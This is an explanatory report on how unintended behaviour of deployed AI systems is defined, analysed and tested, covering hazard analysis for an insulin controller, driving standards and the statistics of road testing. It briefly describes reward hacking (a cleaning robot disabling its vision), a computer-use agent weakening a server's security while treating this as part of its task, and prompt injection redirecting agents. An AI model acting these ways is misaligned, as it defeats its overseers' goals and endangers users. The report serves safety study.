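# Unintended behaviour of deployed AI systems in high-stakes sectors: how it is identified, reduced and regulated

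## Deciding whether a behaviour is unintended

Unintended behaviour in a deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system is harmful or unsafe conduct that departs from what the system's developer, deployer or user wanted and that no attacker caused. The developer builds the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or taxi operator, puts it to use. One company can be both. AI systems now drive cars, flag patients who may be getting sicker, place trades, help officials decide who receives benefits, and operate computers for their users. Some have caused harm that nobody intended. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set home-care hours for disabled people and drastically cut them for many whose health had not changed since the year before.

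The people who deal with unintended behaviour include engineers, hospital safety staff, regulators and accident investigators. They look for it before release, put safeguards around the system, monitor it in use and try to find out whether the fixes worked. They first have to agree on what counts as unintended, and definitions differ widely. One group may call an event an accident, another a routine error and a third misuse by someone else.

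### Why the code does not settle the question

A person writes each step of a conventional program. If benefits software adds four hours of weekly care for an applicant who cannot stand unaided, a line of its code contains that rule. Anyone who can read the programming language can find the line, dispute it and change it.

Engineers build a learned model differently. They choose a general mathematical structure and give a training procedure many examples, such as past applicants and the hours that human assessors awarded them. The procedure adjusts the structure's numbers, called parameters, until its outputs come close to those in the examples. Large models have billions of parameters. The code that runs the trained model mostly multiplies and adds, and much the same code with different parameters might translate French. How the model treats an applicant who cannot stand depends on parameters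 that nobody wrote, and no line of code states it. People find out how such a model behaves mainly by running it on cases, and they can only try a small fraction of the cases it will be used on.

Repair is also harder. Hoffmann notes that a known security flaw in a learned model may have no effective patch, or that the patch may cost too much or create new problems elsewhere.

Errors in readable code can still go unnoticed if nobody inspects it. In Arkansas, the algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of the program's beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

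A conventional program has a bug when its code doesn't do what its specification requires. A learned model often has no complete specification, only examples and a score to maximise, so anyone who says that it has misbehaved has to appeal to what somebody wanted it to do.

### Departures from the designer's aim

The best-known definition judges a system's behaviour against what its designer intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built and deployed for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The paper sorts accidents by where the process went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

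If the designer wrote down the wrong objective, harm follows even with perfect learning and unlimited data. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, which is a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision, which is called reward hacking. In other cases, the designer can recognise good behaviour but cannot check it often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few checks it gets. Even when the objective is right, the system may learn badly because it had too little data, the data were badly chosen, or the model was too simple.

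Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it handles in use, is also one of these faults of learning. For example, cleaning methods that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. With distribution shift, Amodei and colleagues worry most about silent errors, where the model makes a bad decision without any sign that the case is unfamiliar.

Negative side effects have since become a research topic of their own. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines them as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. It gives the example of a driverless car that engineers have carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians, but that soaks them by driving through a puddle at speed. Driving through the puddle at speed is optimal for a system that minimises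 travel time.

Saisubramanian and colleagues do not trace every side effect to a wrong objective. In Boston, driverless cars instructed not to hit obstacles stopped in front of gulls that would not move. The objective was reasonable, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward startles a bird, which engineers later added. Saisubramanian and colleagues also sort side effects by properties such as severity, reversibility and frequency. For someone searching for side effects, the most important property is probably whether they stop the system from finishing its task. Those that do are fairly easy to spot. The puddle is harder to detect because the car arrives on time and every measure of success looks fine.

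The puddle example also shows a weakness in the word "unexpected". If the developer learns that the car splashes pedestrians and releases it anyway, it expects later splashes, so they are not accidents on a literal reading of the 2016 definition.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) make a similar point using two fatal crashes. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a Tesla driver died in Florida in 2016 while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature. Raji and Dobbe argue that both products were in effect on public trial and that their makers expected them to fail at times. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crashes and put much of the blame on things other than the software's error. Uber's managers could review what the safety operators did behind the wheel but rarely did so, and Tesla's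 method of checking that the driver was paying attention did not work well enough.

Raji and Dobbe's other complaint concerns people the designer never consulted. Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. The release served the company's purpose but harmed subscribers by exposing their private information, and a class action followed. Raji and Dobbe conclude that a safety vocabulary has to cover engineering practice, institutions and affected communities as well as technical intent.

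The objection rules out "unexpected" as the test and shows that the designer cannot be the only reference point. It is weaker against a test based on intention. Nobody at Uber wanted a pedestrian to die, so if the test is what people wanted rather than what they foresaw, both crashes count as unintended. The Netflix case is different because the company chose the release itself. A harm that an organisation knowingly accepts in return for a benefit may deserve regulation as much as an accident does, but it needs remedies other than better testing.

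### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Organisations that keep records of AI harm mostly leave intention out of their definitions. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms it lists are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

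The word "use" makes this definition very broad. If a fraudster empties someone's bank account with a voice clone that works perfectly, that is an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 proposal for the United States, has a similar "effects-based" definition. Such definitions are practical because an outsider can often establish that a person was hurt, while the evidence of what a company intended is in its internal documents.

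Harm-based definitions disagree about near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, counts an alleged "harm or near harm event" as an incident (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). If a driverless car stops just short of hitting a cyclist, that event is an incident under the database's definition but at most a hazard under the OECD's. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains two of the database's own labels. An "issue" is a harm that has not occurred yet, and a "variant" is an event that shares its causes, harms and type of system with an incident already on file. Another collection, AIAAIC, also includes controversies, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). Reporting laws are generally narrower, and the European Union's AI Act excludes near misses.

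An incident is an event in which harm occurred, and a near miss is an event that almost caused harm. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a known blind spot in a car's sensors, whether or not anything has happened yet.

### Mechanisms and the MIT taxonomy

A set of incidents that mixes fraud with malfunction is of little use to an engineer, so researchers have tried to classify incidents by intent after the fact. Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on reviews of more than 200 incidents to identify six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: harm by design, where the developer builds the system to do damage; misuse, where a user uses the system maliciously; and attacks on the system.

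The other three are unintentional. AI failures cover errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Failures of human oversight occur when the people supervising a system do not catch or overrule a bad output. Integration harm arises when a system works as intended and nobody attacks it or uses it maliciously, but its normal operation does damage in the setting where it is used. Hoffmann's example is a scheduling tool at the coffee chain Starbucks that matched staff shifts to predicted store traffic and left workers with unstable hours at short notice.

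She then applied the scheme to a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. AI failures played a part in 89 of them, more than any other mechanism, and most incidents involved unintentional mechanisms. In 48 cases she could not tell whether someone had built a system to do harm or misused an existing one.

Hoffmann acknowledges that intention is a spectrum. Negligence and reckless disregard of obvious risks fall between unforeseeable accidents and deliberate injury, and outsiders rarely see the deliberations that would tell them apart. She treats edge cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This is a sensible default, but it probably inflates the number of cases classed as unintentional, because a company that keeps its deliberations private gets the benefit of the doubt.

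Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere built a causal taxonomy of AI risks, published in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). It classifies each risk by the entity that causes it (human, AI or other), by intent, and by whether it occurs before or after deployment. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. Intent is recorded separately from the entity, so a human can cause an unintentional risk, for instance by choosing poor training data. Of 1,612 risks taken from 65 earlier classifications, 35% were presented there as unintentional and 34% as intentional, and the intent was unclear for the rest.

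Those percentages describe what authors have written about. For real cases, an automatic classification of the AI Incident Database labels 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. The definition has two weaknesses. It relies on the word "unexpected", which raises the same problem as the puddle example. It also does not specify whose goal is at issue, which matters when a scammer, a platform and a software company are all involved in one event.

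### Misreadings and slips by AI agents

The narrowest definition of unintended behaviour comes from research on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software, websites or other tools. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for calling behaviour unintended in agents that operate a computer.

- The behaviour deviates from what the user intended, as a reader would infer it from the instruction.
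- It arises from harmless instructions and surroundings, with no attack.
- It is unsafe: it breaks a safety constraint that the instruction states or that users, developers and other stakeholders would take for granted.
- It is distinct from a general mistake, meaning that the agent takes coordinated steps towards the harmful outcome.

One of their examples meets all four criteria. An agent was asked to configure a server so that a single account had limited privileges. It turned on password login for the whole machine, which made every account easier to break into. In its written reasoning, the agent treated the change as part of the job. An agent that understands it should save a file but clicks Delete by accident does not qualify.

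The last condition reflects a view about research priorities. Jones and colleagues, who went on to provoke such behaviour with slightly reworded everyday tasks, expect more capable agents to misclick less often, but are less confident that capability alone will stop them from misreading what people want. To distinguish misclicks from misreadings, they read the agent's written reasoning, which they acknowledge is an imperfect guide to how it arrived at its action. The condition makes sense for choosing what to study but would be a poor rule for an incident log, because the owner of the deleted file has lost it whether the agent misclicked or misread the request.

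Researchers also disagree about whether harm caused by an attack counts as unintended. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses "unintentional harm" for anything harmful that an agent does for a well-meaning operator, including as a result of prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file redirects the agent. Jones and colleagues exclude prompt injection. The broader definition suits *Who Owns This Agent?*, which aims to trace a misbehaving agent to its owner. The narrower one is better for choosing safeguards because attackers, unlike misunderstandings, adapt to each new defence.

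### Whose intention counts

All of these definitions are harder to apply when several parties want different things. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, a tool that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. The vendor says the score should inform decisions, not make them. But many states require prescribers to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences rely heavily on the score, and patients in chronic pain struggle to get medication. It is hard to classify this result as intended or unintended, because the vendor disclaims it while the law encourages it.

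Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the one its provider (roughly what this report calls the developer) states in its documentation. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) bases its coding of incidents on this idea. It counts harm from a system's errors or bias as within the intended purpose if people were using the system for what it is evidently for. It counts any use that does not accord with that purpose as misuse, even if everyone involved meant well. Hoffmann reserves "misuse" for malicious use, so a hospital that uses a tool beyond its intended purpose in good faith is misusing it by the first definition but not by Hoffmann's.

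A stated purpose is useful because outsiders can look it up. Relying on it also gives developers a reason to define the purpose narrowly, since the deployer becomes responsible for every use they leave out.

The "or" in the working definition at the start is also a flaw. If a behaviour is unintended whenever the developer, deployer or user did not want it, then a voice-cloning scam is unintended, because the developer of the cloning software did not want it. The better test is that none of the three sought the harm and no outsider engineered it. It is worth recording whose stated purpose the behaviour departed from, but as a separate fact.

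Regulators are involved at that second step. A regulator seldom has a goal for the system, but it sets the operating conditions for its approval, such as the roads, weather, patients, markets or tasks the approval covers. Use outside those conditions shows that someone broke or stretched the approval, but not whether anyone wanted harm. The people affected by the system, whom Raji and Dobbe rightly want included, can give their view on whether harm occurred at all.

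This test is lenient towards a deployer who foresaw the harm and accepted it for the sake of another goal. Starbucks may have been such a deployer; Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company set out to cause hardship. If all foreseen harm counted as intended, every car crash would be intentional, because every car maker knows that some of its cars will crash. It seems better to keep "sought" as the test and to note separately what the organisation knew and when, since blame and liability often depend on that.

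### Three cases and how to count them

Three simple cases, two of them invented from scratch and one adapted from Jones and colleagues, show how far the definitions diverge.

A benefits agency's software specification mistakenly treats a one-off back payment as monthly income. The software follows the specification exactly and stops payments to 4,000 families. An AI agent told to save a report clicks Delete instead, and there is no backup. A regulator approved a fracture-detection tool only for adults, but a hospital uses it on children, and it misses fractures in 30 of them.

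| Definition | Benefits program | Delete click | Tool used on children | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (Amodei and colleagues) | Yes: wrong objective | Yes: model error | Arguable: the designer had adults in mind | 2 or 3 |
| Incident (OECD) | Yes | Yes, if the loss counts as harm to property | Yes | 2 or 3 |
| Unintentional mechanism (Hoffmann) | Yes: AI failure | Yes: AI failure | Yes: AI failure or integration harm | 3 |
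| Harm within the intended purpose (Allmendinger and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No: misuse by the deployer | 2 |
| Unintended agent behaviour (Jones and colleagues) | No | No: general mistake | No | 0 |

The zero in the bottom row is a little unfair to Jones and colleagues, because they wrote their definition for agents and only the Delete click is within its scope. The benefits column also assumes that the program is an AI system, which is open to dispute. If the program is a set of hand-written rules, Allmendinger and colleagues would exclude it as a generic IT failure, whereas Hoffmann counts the Arkansas algorithm as an AI failure without discussing whether it learned anything. The distinction makes no difference to the 4,000 families, and there is little reason to exclude the program if the purpose is to find and fix such errors.

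All three cases are unintended if the test is that nobody sought the harm. Use outside an approval is a serious additional fact in the hospital case, but it does not change that classification.

The cases also raise the question of whether to count incidents or harms. Allmendinger and colleagues count one harmful event, or one continuous episode, as one incident, so the benefits program and the deleted report each count as one. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with an estimated two harms in total. For 2025 they found 12 entries and an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms, because a few entries each covered a large number of users.

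The headline totals are therefore hard to compare. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's monitor has averaged more than 300 a month and reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Much of this roughly tenfold gap may come from differences in definition and method, since the monitor groups news reports automatically and includes hazards. In September 2026 the OECD page showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards together. When Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's records since 2016 for actual harm and merged duplicates, they found 6,129 incidents that were not already in the other two databases.

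Excluding intentional harm reduces the totals further. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues pooled from three databases, 3,828 (43%) fall under malicious actors and misuse. In the automatic MIT classification, 42% of cases are intentional. So around two-fifths of recorded AI incidents are probably not unintended behaviour in any sense, and a rise in the total could come entirely from fraud.

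### Four causes

For anyone repairing a system, the cause of a behaviour is the most useful thing to know, because it points to the remedy. The mechanisms and taxonomies above can be grouped, with some loss of detail, into four causes.

A system has a wrong objective when it does well by its written goal or specification and the harm comes from what that goal leaves out. The test, which follows Amodei and colleagues, is whether a perfect system with the same goal would still do the damage. It would for the benefits program and the car in the puddle. An AI agent's goal is the user's instruction, which is nearly always incomplete, so the server with password login for everyone belongs here too. The Starbucks tool arguably does as well, because it favoured cost savings and gave no weight to predictable hours, and a different objective might have removed much of the problem. Hoffmann, however,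 classes it as integration harm. The remedy for a wrong objective is to change what the system aims at.

Distribution shift is the cause when the goal is sound and the model does well on cases like those it learned from but fails on others. The fracture tool used on children is a clear example. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a stranger one, in which a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. This problem emerged only after such machines went on sale in Asia. Comparing error rates on familiar and unfamiliar cases is the natural way to check for distribution shift. The remedies are to keep the system within its operating conditions or to gather data from the new setting, then retrain and retest the system.

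In faulty integration, the component performs about as well as people knew it would, and the harm comes from how they connected it to other software, staff or routines. Hoffmann reports that ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, led to about 70 police dispatches a day in Chicago, and an evaluation found that officers then reached emergency callers more slowly. Better gunshot detection alone would not free up those officers. The Delete click could also go here, though this is a judgement call. Every learned model makes some errors, even on familiar cases, but a deployer can fix today an arrangement that lets one stray click permanently destroy a file.

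Failed human oversight covers cases in which a person was responsible for catching an error and missed it. An English-testing company used voice recognition to detect cheating by British visa applicants. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, and human reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid. Hoffmann suspects the reviewers showed automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated system's output when they should question it.

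The label "failed oversight" needs the most caution, because it always involves an earlier error that the person missed, and it is convenient for developers to blame the last person involved. US investigators found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system handed back control less than a second before impact, when the driver could probably have done little. A record should therefore never list failed oversight as the only cause.

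Causes often overlap, and investigators seldom know all of them at the outset. One of the schemes that Sidhu and colleagues review marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", a practice worth copying. Investigators applying it to the Tempe crash, as Raji and Dobbe describe it, would mark failed oversight as known, because the operator was looking at a phone and managers seldom checked. They would mark distribution shift as potential, because the software did not identify a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk, but the engineers would need to establish whether its training had included enough such pedestrians.

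## Looking for unintended behaviour before release

Before release, engineers have no crash to work backwards from, so they start by writing down what the system is for and the conditions it will operate in. They list the harms it could cause and work out how each could arise. Then they test the system and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They usually repeat these steps, because when a test exposes a new hazard, they have to return to the design.

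Even the first step is difficult for a learned model, because it seldom has a complete specification. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, ask what engineers should check such a model against. A written statement of what the system should do and under what conditions partly fills this gap. It cannot cover every image a camera might produce, but it can set requirements that testers can check. For example, it can require a car to keep a safe distance from pedestrians when driving on city streets at up to 40 miles an hour, in rain but not in snow.

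### From a loss to a safety constraint

Older methods of hazard analysis look for parts that might fail. A fault tree, for example, starts from an accident and branches back through the failures that could combine to cause it. These methods do badly on accidents in which every part works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that crashed even though its sensors, engines and software worked as specified. The software had to shut down the descent engines on touchdown. When the legs unfolded, the touchdown sensors sent false signals. Engineers expected those signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the ground.

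Leveson's alternative, the accident model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) summarises the model as layers of control, in which regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations and operators constrain the machine. Accidents happen when nobody enforces a needed constraint, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late.

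System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies this model before anything has gone wrong. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw the control loops and identify when each command would be unsafe. Then they look for reasons why the system might issue the command in those circumstances, and why a safe command might not be carried out. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards and describing them without words such as "unsafe" and "unintended", because the list is supposed to define what unsafe means.

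*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to an insulin-dosing controller that researchers in Canada were developing. Many people with diabetes need injections of insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. In an artificial pancreas, a sensor measures glucose, a controller computes the dose and a pump delivers it. The Canadian controller would learn to choose doses by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward score, and would give them without a person approving each one.

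The most serious loss is the patient's injury or death. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* notes that too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause a coma or death. The hazard that leads to this loss is the artificial pancreas giving a larger dose than the patient needs at that moment. Rismani and colleagues list one other hazard for the device, a dose that is too small. Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues' *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (2016) lists the same two hazards first. Analysts distinguish losses from hazards because designers control only some of what leads to a loss. Designers can constrain the dose, but they can't control whether a patient skips lunch or has someone nearby to help.

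The controller tells the pump how much insulin to deliver and when. Whether a command is safe depends on the context, since the same dose may be appropriate after dinner and dangerous during a run. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a command can be unsafe and maintain that the list is provably complete. The table applies them to the insulin controller, with wording invented for illustration. Its right-hand column turns each unsafe command into a requirement that the controller shall, or shall not, give that command in that context, following the pattern in Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020).

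| Problem with the command | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Giving it is dangerous | The controller commands insulin while glucose is already low | It must not command insulin while glucose is below a set limit |
| Withholding it is dangerous | It commands none while glucose is high and rising | It must command insulin when glucose stays above an upper limit |
| The timing is wrong | The dose for a meal comes two hours late, when glucose is falling | It must deliver a meal dose within a set time or recalculate it |
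| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A raised flow continues after glucose returns to normal | It must end the raised flow once glucose is back in range |

The top row links death or injury to an excessive dose, the dose to a command for insulin at low glucose, and the command to a rule forbidding it. The rule doesn't specify how to implement it. One established solution switches the pump off when glucose is too low. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* mentions a version that acts on predicted low glucose and that researchers had tested over more than 7,000 patient-nights at home.

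The analysts must then work out how the controller could break the rule. The sensor might read too high, so that the controller receives a normal glucose reading when the true level is low. The reward might favour quick drops in glucose over the patient's longer-term health. In products that rely on the user to request a dose for each meal, the user may misjudge how much carbohydrate it contains. *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* cites a survey in which 82% of adults with diabetes overestimated the carbohydrate in familiar foods, by 40% on average.

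Safeguards need the same analysis, because they can indirectly cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Commercial systems cap the insulin that the algorithm can deliver by itself, to guard against overdoses. During an illness or after a fatty meal, the cap may leave glucose too high, so users add a manual dose. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* warns that they may overcorrect and send glucose too low. An analyst would miss this risk if their diagram of the control loop left out the user's manual doses.

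How much STPA finds depends heavily on who does it. Rismani and colleagues identified 17 unsafe control actions in the device itself and an initial list of seven scenarios that could cause them, including a badly designed reward, a faulty glucose sensor and a damaged pump. The list doesn't explicitly include exercise, although *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* gives it as a leading cause of low glucose. Exercise might fall under "improper design and training", but an analyst would have to think of it. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) states more generally that identifying unsafe control actions takes deep knowledge of the system.

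Leveson and Thomas report that, in many comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found and more, at lower cost. They developed the method and give few details of the comparisons, so the claim about cost in particular deserves some caution. The broader coverage is easier to believe, because STPA looks for bad interactions as well as broken parts. It is deliberately a worst-case method and does not produce a probability. A team that has finished it still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

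### Hazards with nothing broken

The car industry has separate standards for failures and for problems like the Mars lander's. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually shortened to SOTIF, covers hazards from what it calls functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits to what the equipment can do.

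A component that seems harmless under one standard can be very important under the other. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), a perception module may need only ordinary quality management under the rules for faults but still create a hazard by failing to recognise objects on the road in certain conditions.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a car passing a row of parked vehicles. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. This causes trouble only when a pedestrian is behind one of the vehicles, and that is the triggering condition. Engineers could require the car to slow down beside parked vehicles, and could also require the training data to contain labelled examples of hidden areas. Data requirements fall under ISO/PAS 8800,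 a companion document on AI in road vehicles.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI components that meet their safety requirements for only some of their inputs. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) addresses this problem in software that detects objects in laser scans. Such software can meet an error target by rejecting its uncertain detections, but an uncertainty cut-off that works in one set of conditions may fail in another. Engineers therefore need to check under which conditions the target holds, as well as whether it holds on average.

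ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers can test a scenario in Area 2, change the design and test again until the scenario belongs in Area 1. Area 3 is harder because they cannot write a test for a scenario they have not thought of. The standard requires evidence that the risk from Area 3 is acceptable, and recommends exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests to get it. "Known" means known to the people doing the analysis. Most drivers have seen a pedestrian cross away from a crosswalk, as happened in the Tempe crash, but that scenario stays in Area 3 for a team that has not listed it.

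The standard does not cover attacks or deliberate abuse. ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who uses a fake hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The standard does cover misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention while a driver-assistance system is on. This limit is sensible, because a company that sells a system needing constant supervision should expect drivers to get bored.

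### Four ways of testing

By this stage the engineers have a list of hazards and suspected triggers. They can look for unintended behaviour in four main ways, each of which misses different problems.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures in large numbers of described scenarios, including ones too dangerous to stage | Whatever the simulator omits or gets wrong |
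| Closed-course tests | Failures of the real sensors, software and brakes working together | Scenarios nobody staged; there is time for relatively few |
| Trials in real use | Surprises from real surroundings and real people | Events too rare to turn up during the trial |
| Automated search | Unusual combinations that random tests would hardly ever hit | How often the failures occur in normal use; anything outside the search space |

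Simulation is the cheapest way to test systematically. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines a list of 21 driving behaviours with operating conditions to produce families of scenarios, each with pass and fail criteria. It also uses the list to calculate a coverage score, which measures how many of the behaviours a set of tests has exercised. A high score is useful evidence, but only about the listed behaviours and conditions.

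Simulators also leave things out, so testing in them can miss some failures. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a problem from the 1970s and 1980s with controllers that adjusted themselves to the plant they were running. Some ran smoothly for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate and then settled down again. During quiet periods, the incoming signal carried too little information to keep the controller's estimates accurate, so the estimates drifted. The problem occurred only when the controller was running a real plant, and designers could not predict it.

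On a closed course, engineers test the real machine in situations they choose, for example by pushing a dummy into a car's path. Medical researchers do something similar when they give an insulin controller a deliberately difficult meal dose, as in the Omnipod tests. The results are more believable than a simulation of the same event, but they take longer to obtain, and someone has to think of the event first.

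Trials in real settings can begin before anyone acts on the system's output. Rismani and colleagues describe a model at a Dutch hospital that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in premature babies. It runs in "shadow mode", producing predictions from live data that clinicians do not use. The hospital can compare the predictions with what happened to the babies without risking a wrong treatment. But it cannot find out this way whether doctors would start to ignore the alarms if there were too many, one of the dangers identified using STPA for the same model.

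Automated search uses a program to look for failures. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) presents a tool that describes layouts such as a narrow passage or a hidden object, builds them in a game engine and flags any in which the navigation software crosses a safety boundary. Flagging a layout moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, where engineers can work on it. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an experiment in which disturbances chosen to cause failures exposed some in a learned agent that testers would otherwise have been extremely unlikely to find. Jones and colleagues also used automated search to find failures in AI agents, by rewording the agents' tasks.

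People can also look for unintended behaviour themselves, which developers of language models call red teaming. Popchanovska and colleagues note that red teaming is good at finding rare, serious weaknesses but takes a lot of resources and may not systematically cover whole classes of risk.

If a program that searches for the worst cases finds 40 ways to make a car hit a cyclist, that does not show how often the car would hit cyclists in traffic. If it finds none, the search may have been too narrow or too weak. Estimating a failure rate requires cases that resemble normal use.

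### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely, so after seeing one we can reject the large values of p. The usual convention is to reject every value that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies

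(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

When n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If a fracture-detection tool finds all 60 fractures in a hospital's test, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of 60 fractures is too small to show that.

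Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that ISO 21448 contains the same calculation for distance driven. The required distance without an event is −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable rate of events per mile and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous. With α at 5%, the numerator is again about 3.

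For road deaths, a natural choice for A is the rate for existing traffic. The United States had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road safety agency. The estimate for the first quarter of 2026, in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), is lower still at 0.99, but the rate varies with the season and a full year is the better benchmark. The calculation is then

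3 ÷ (1.10 per 100 million miles) ≈ 273 million miles

A developer would need to test its self-driving cars over about 273 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than average traffic. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are at least twice as safe as average would take 545 million miles, again without a death.

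A car that exactly matched the average would be expected to have three deaths in that distance, with only a 5% chance of none. Even a car twice as safe would pass only 22% of the time. Allowing for one death from the start raises the distance to about 431 million miles. The developer cannot keep driving after a death until the average looks better. Betschinske and colleagues point out that extending a failed test makes it more likely that a dangerous system will pass.

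The formula also assumes that events are independent, that their rate is constant and that the test miles resemble future driving. Miles driven mostly on dry suburban roads are weak evidence about safety on icy ones, and miles driven before a substantial software update may not apply to the updated system. A road test of hundreds of millions of miles would also expose the public to much of the risk that testing before release is supposed to rule out.

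Counting something more common than deaths can shorten the test. Betschinske and colleagues use the example of automatic emergency braking, which could brake for no reason and cause the vehicle behind to hit the car. Suppose one needless braking in 50 leads to a collision (an invented figure). The tolerable rate of needless braking is then 50 times the tolerable rate of collisions, and the test can be 50 times shorter. But this reduction depends on the one-in-50 figure, which has to come from other data and may not carry over to a new system that brakes harder or in different places.

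Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways of reducing road testing, including simulated test drives, statistical methods that use prior knowledge, and routes chosen to produce more difficult situations. They conclude that nothing they found can fully replace driving on real roads, and they give simulated test drives their lowest mark for readiness. They say the ratings are their own judgement. A car-parts company funded the work, which if anything makes the conclusion more credible, since the company would gain from cheaper tests.

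Developers can still learn a lot about hard braking and minor collisions from a few million miles of test driving. But no affordable test before release can establish the risk of deaths, so developers have to combine test results with other reasons for thinking the system safe.

### Building a safety case

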